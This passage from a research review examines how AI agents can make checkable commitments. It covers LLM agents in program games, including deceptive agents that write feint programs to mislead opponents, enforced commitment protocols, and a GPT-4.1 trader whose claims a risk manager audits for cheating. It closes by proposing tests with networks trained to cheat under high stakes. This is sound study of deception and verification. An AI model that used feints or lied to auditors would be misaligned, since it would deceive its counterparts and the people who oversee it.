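The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. They rarely tried to exploit their opponents. The deceptive agents tried to do so most often, and only they used feints, programs designed mainly to mislead the opponent, with any frequency. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game wrote a program that simulated its opponent's reply to each possible move and picked the move with the best result.

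The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents, who lost only a few points to the others. Simulations based on the average payoffs modeled populations in which successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were stable, so code that everyone can read did not guarantee that deception would die out.

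Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how much each program used its opponent's code while running. This use was highest in the first stage and then fell sharply, as the agents switched to programs that responded to past moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and converged on variants of tit for tat. The agents still reacted to each other when they rewrote their programs, and GPT-4o classed only 9.9 percent of the later programs as independent of the opponent's previous program.

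These results can't show how much of the cooperation came from reading code. Players who meet repeatedly can cooperate through tit for tat without access to each other's code, and the main experiments didn't include agents that played without that access.

### Commitments that reveal no policy

Agents may not need to read each other's policies if something else enforces their promises. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) studied games in which every agent starts each round by proposing an action for itself. Each agent then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them. If everyone commits, the game's software carries out the proposals. Otherwise, all the agents act freely.

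Each agent learns what to propose, when to commit and how to act if there is no deal. In ordinary learning, an agent treats the others as part of its environment, but here it also learns how its proposal affects their willingness to commit. One version of the method gives agents access to each other's policies during training, while the other has them estimate those policies, so none are revealed.

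In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both versions of the new method learned to propose and commit to mutual cooperation, although the version with estimates fluctuated more before it settled. Agents that learned independently ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments. Agents with one type of mediator came second to the new method, and agents with another type did not settle on either outcome. Zhu and colleagues averaged each result over ten runs.

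The trained agents did not become generally trusting. When a partner proposed to defect, they refused to commit and defected too. Without a joint commitment, their probability of cooperating fell to zero. They would also accept a deal in which the partner cooperated while they defected.

The method also worked in a game where no single round offers a deal that benefits both players. In each round, a player who gives way loses 1 point while the other gains 2. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns, which earns each an average of 0.5 points per round. In a game where up to ten players could contribute to a common fund, the agents agreed to more than 99 percent of the joint proposals.

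The independent learners faced the same payoffs but could not commit, so the comparison with them shows the value of enforcement. The software guaranteed that every agreed action would happen, while someone reading an agent's weights would be trying to find out whether it would. An agent has much less need for a readable network if it deals through a platform that can enforce its agreements.

### Claims that a reader can check

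Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested an intermediate approach in which an agent describes its conduct and the reader checks part of the description. Both agents ran on GPT-4.1. A trader proposed a financial transaction, and a risk manager accepted or rejected it. In about half the cases, the proposal was within the rules but so close to the limit that the risk manager could not decide from the proposal alone. The trader could attach a short text and four checkable claims, including whether it was hedging or speculating. The risk manager audited some proposals, checking between one and four of the claims.

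The risk manager approved more than 96 percent of the borderline proposals when claims were attached, and between 0 and 9 percent when they were not. Each setting covered five runs of 200 cases. Proposals that broke the rules made up at most 1.2 percent of approvals in any reported setting, even when the trader stood to gain more from cheating than it would lose if caught.

Much of the gap in approvals comes from the design, because the rules told the risk manager to reject borderline proposals that came without claims. The effect of the audits is also unclear. Approvals were just as high without audits, and Bańka and Chudziak report that fewer than 1 percent of approvals broke the rules across the first set of runs, including those without audits. They write that deception increases without audits, but their tables have no figures for this. The trader may have been unlikely to lie even without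 audits.

Of the six experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether readers trust a commitment less when an agent's words and behaviour differ. But the rules fixed what happened after a failed audit, so the risk manager never had to decide how much to trust a trader whose claims had proved false. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, each agent described its strategy before writing the code, but its opponent saw only the code.

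### What the experiments guaranteed

In each experiment, the set-up guaranteed something that the reader of a real agent would have to establish:

| Experiment | What the other agent received | What the set-up guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Hutter | A simulation of the agent's move | The simulated policy was the one that played |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | A noisy similarity score | The score came from the real policies |
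| Lin and colleagues | Source code | Nobody could gain by cheating |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Source code | The code on show was the code that ran |
| Zhu and colleagues | Proposed actions | The software enforced every agreement |
| Bańka and Chudziak | Four claims and a short text | Every check compared a claim with the true facts |

A direct test of readability would drop as many of these guarantees as possible. Researchers could train pairs of networks with similar ability, one dense and one readable, and train some of each kind to cheat when the stakes are high. Readers would then play against them, seeing the weights in some games and only past behaviour in others. If readability builds justified trust, readers who see the weights should cooperate more with honest networks and catch more cheats than readers who don't. They should also do both better with readable networks than with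 dense ones. Researchers could also give some networks a false description of their own policy and measure whether readers rely on the description or the weights.
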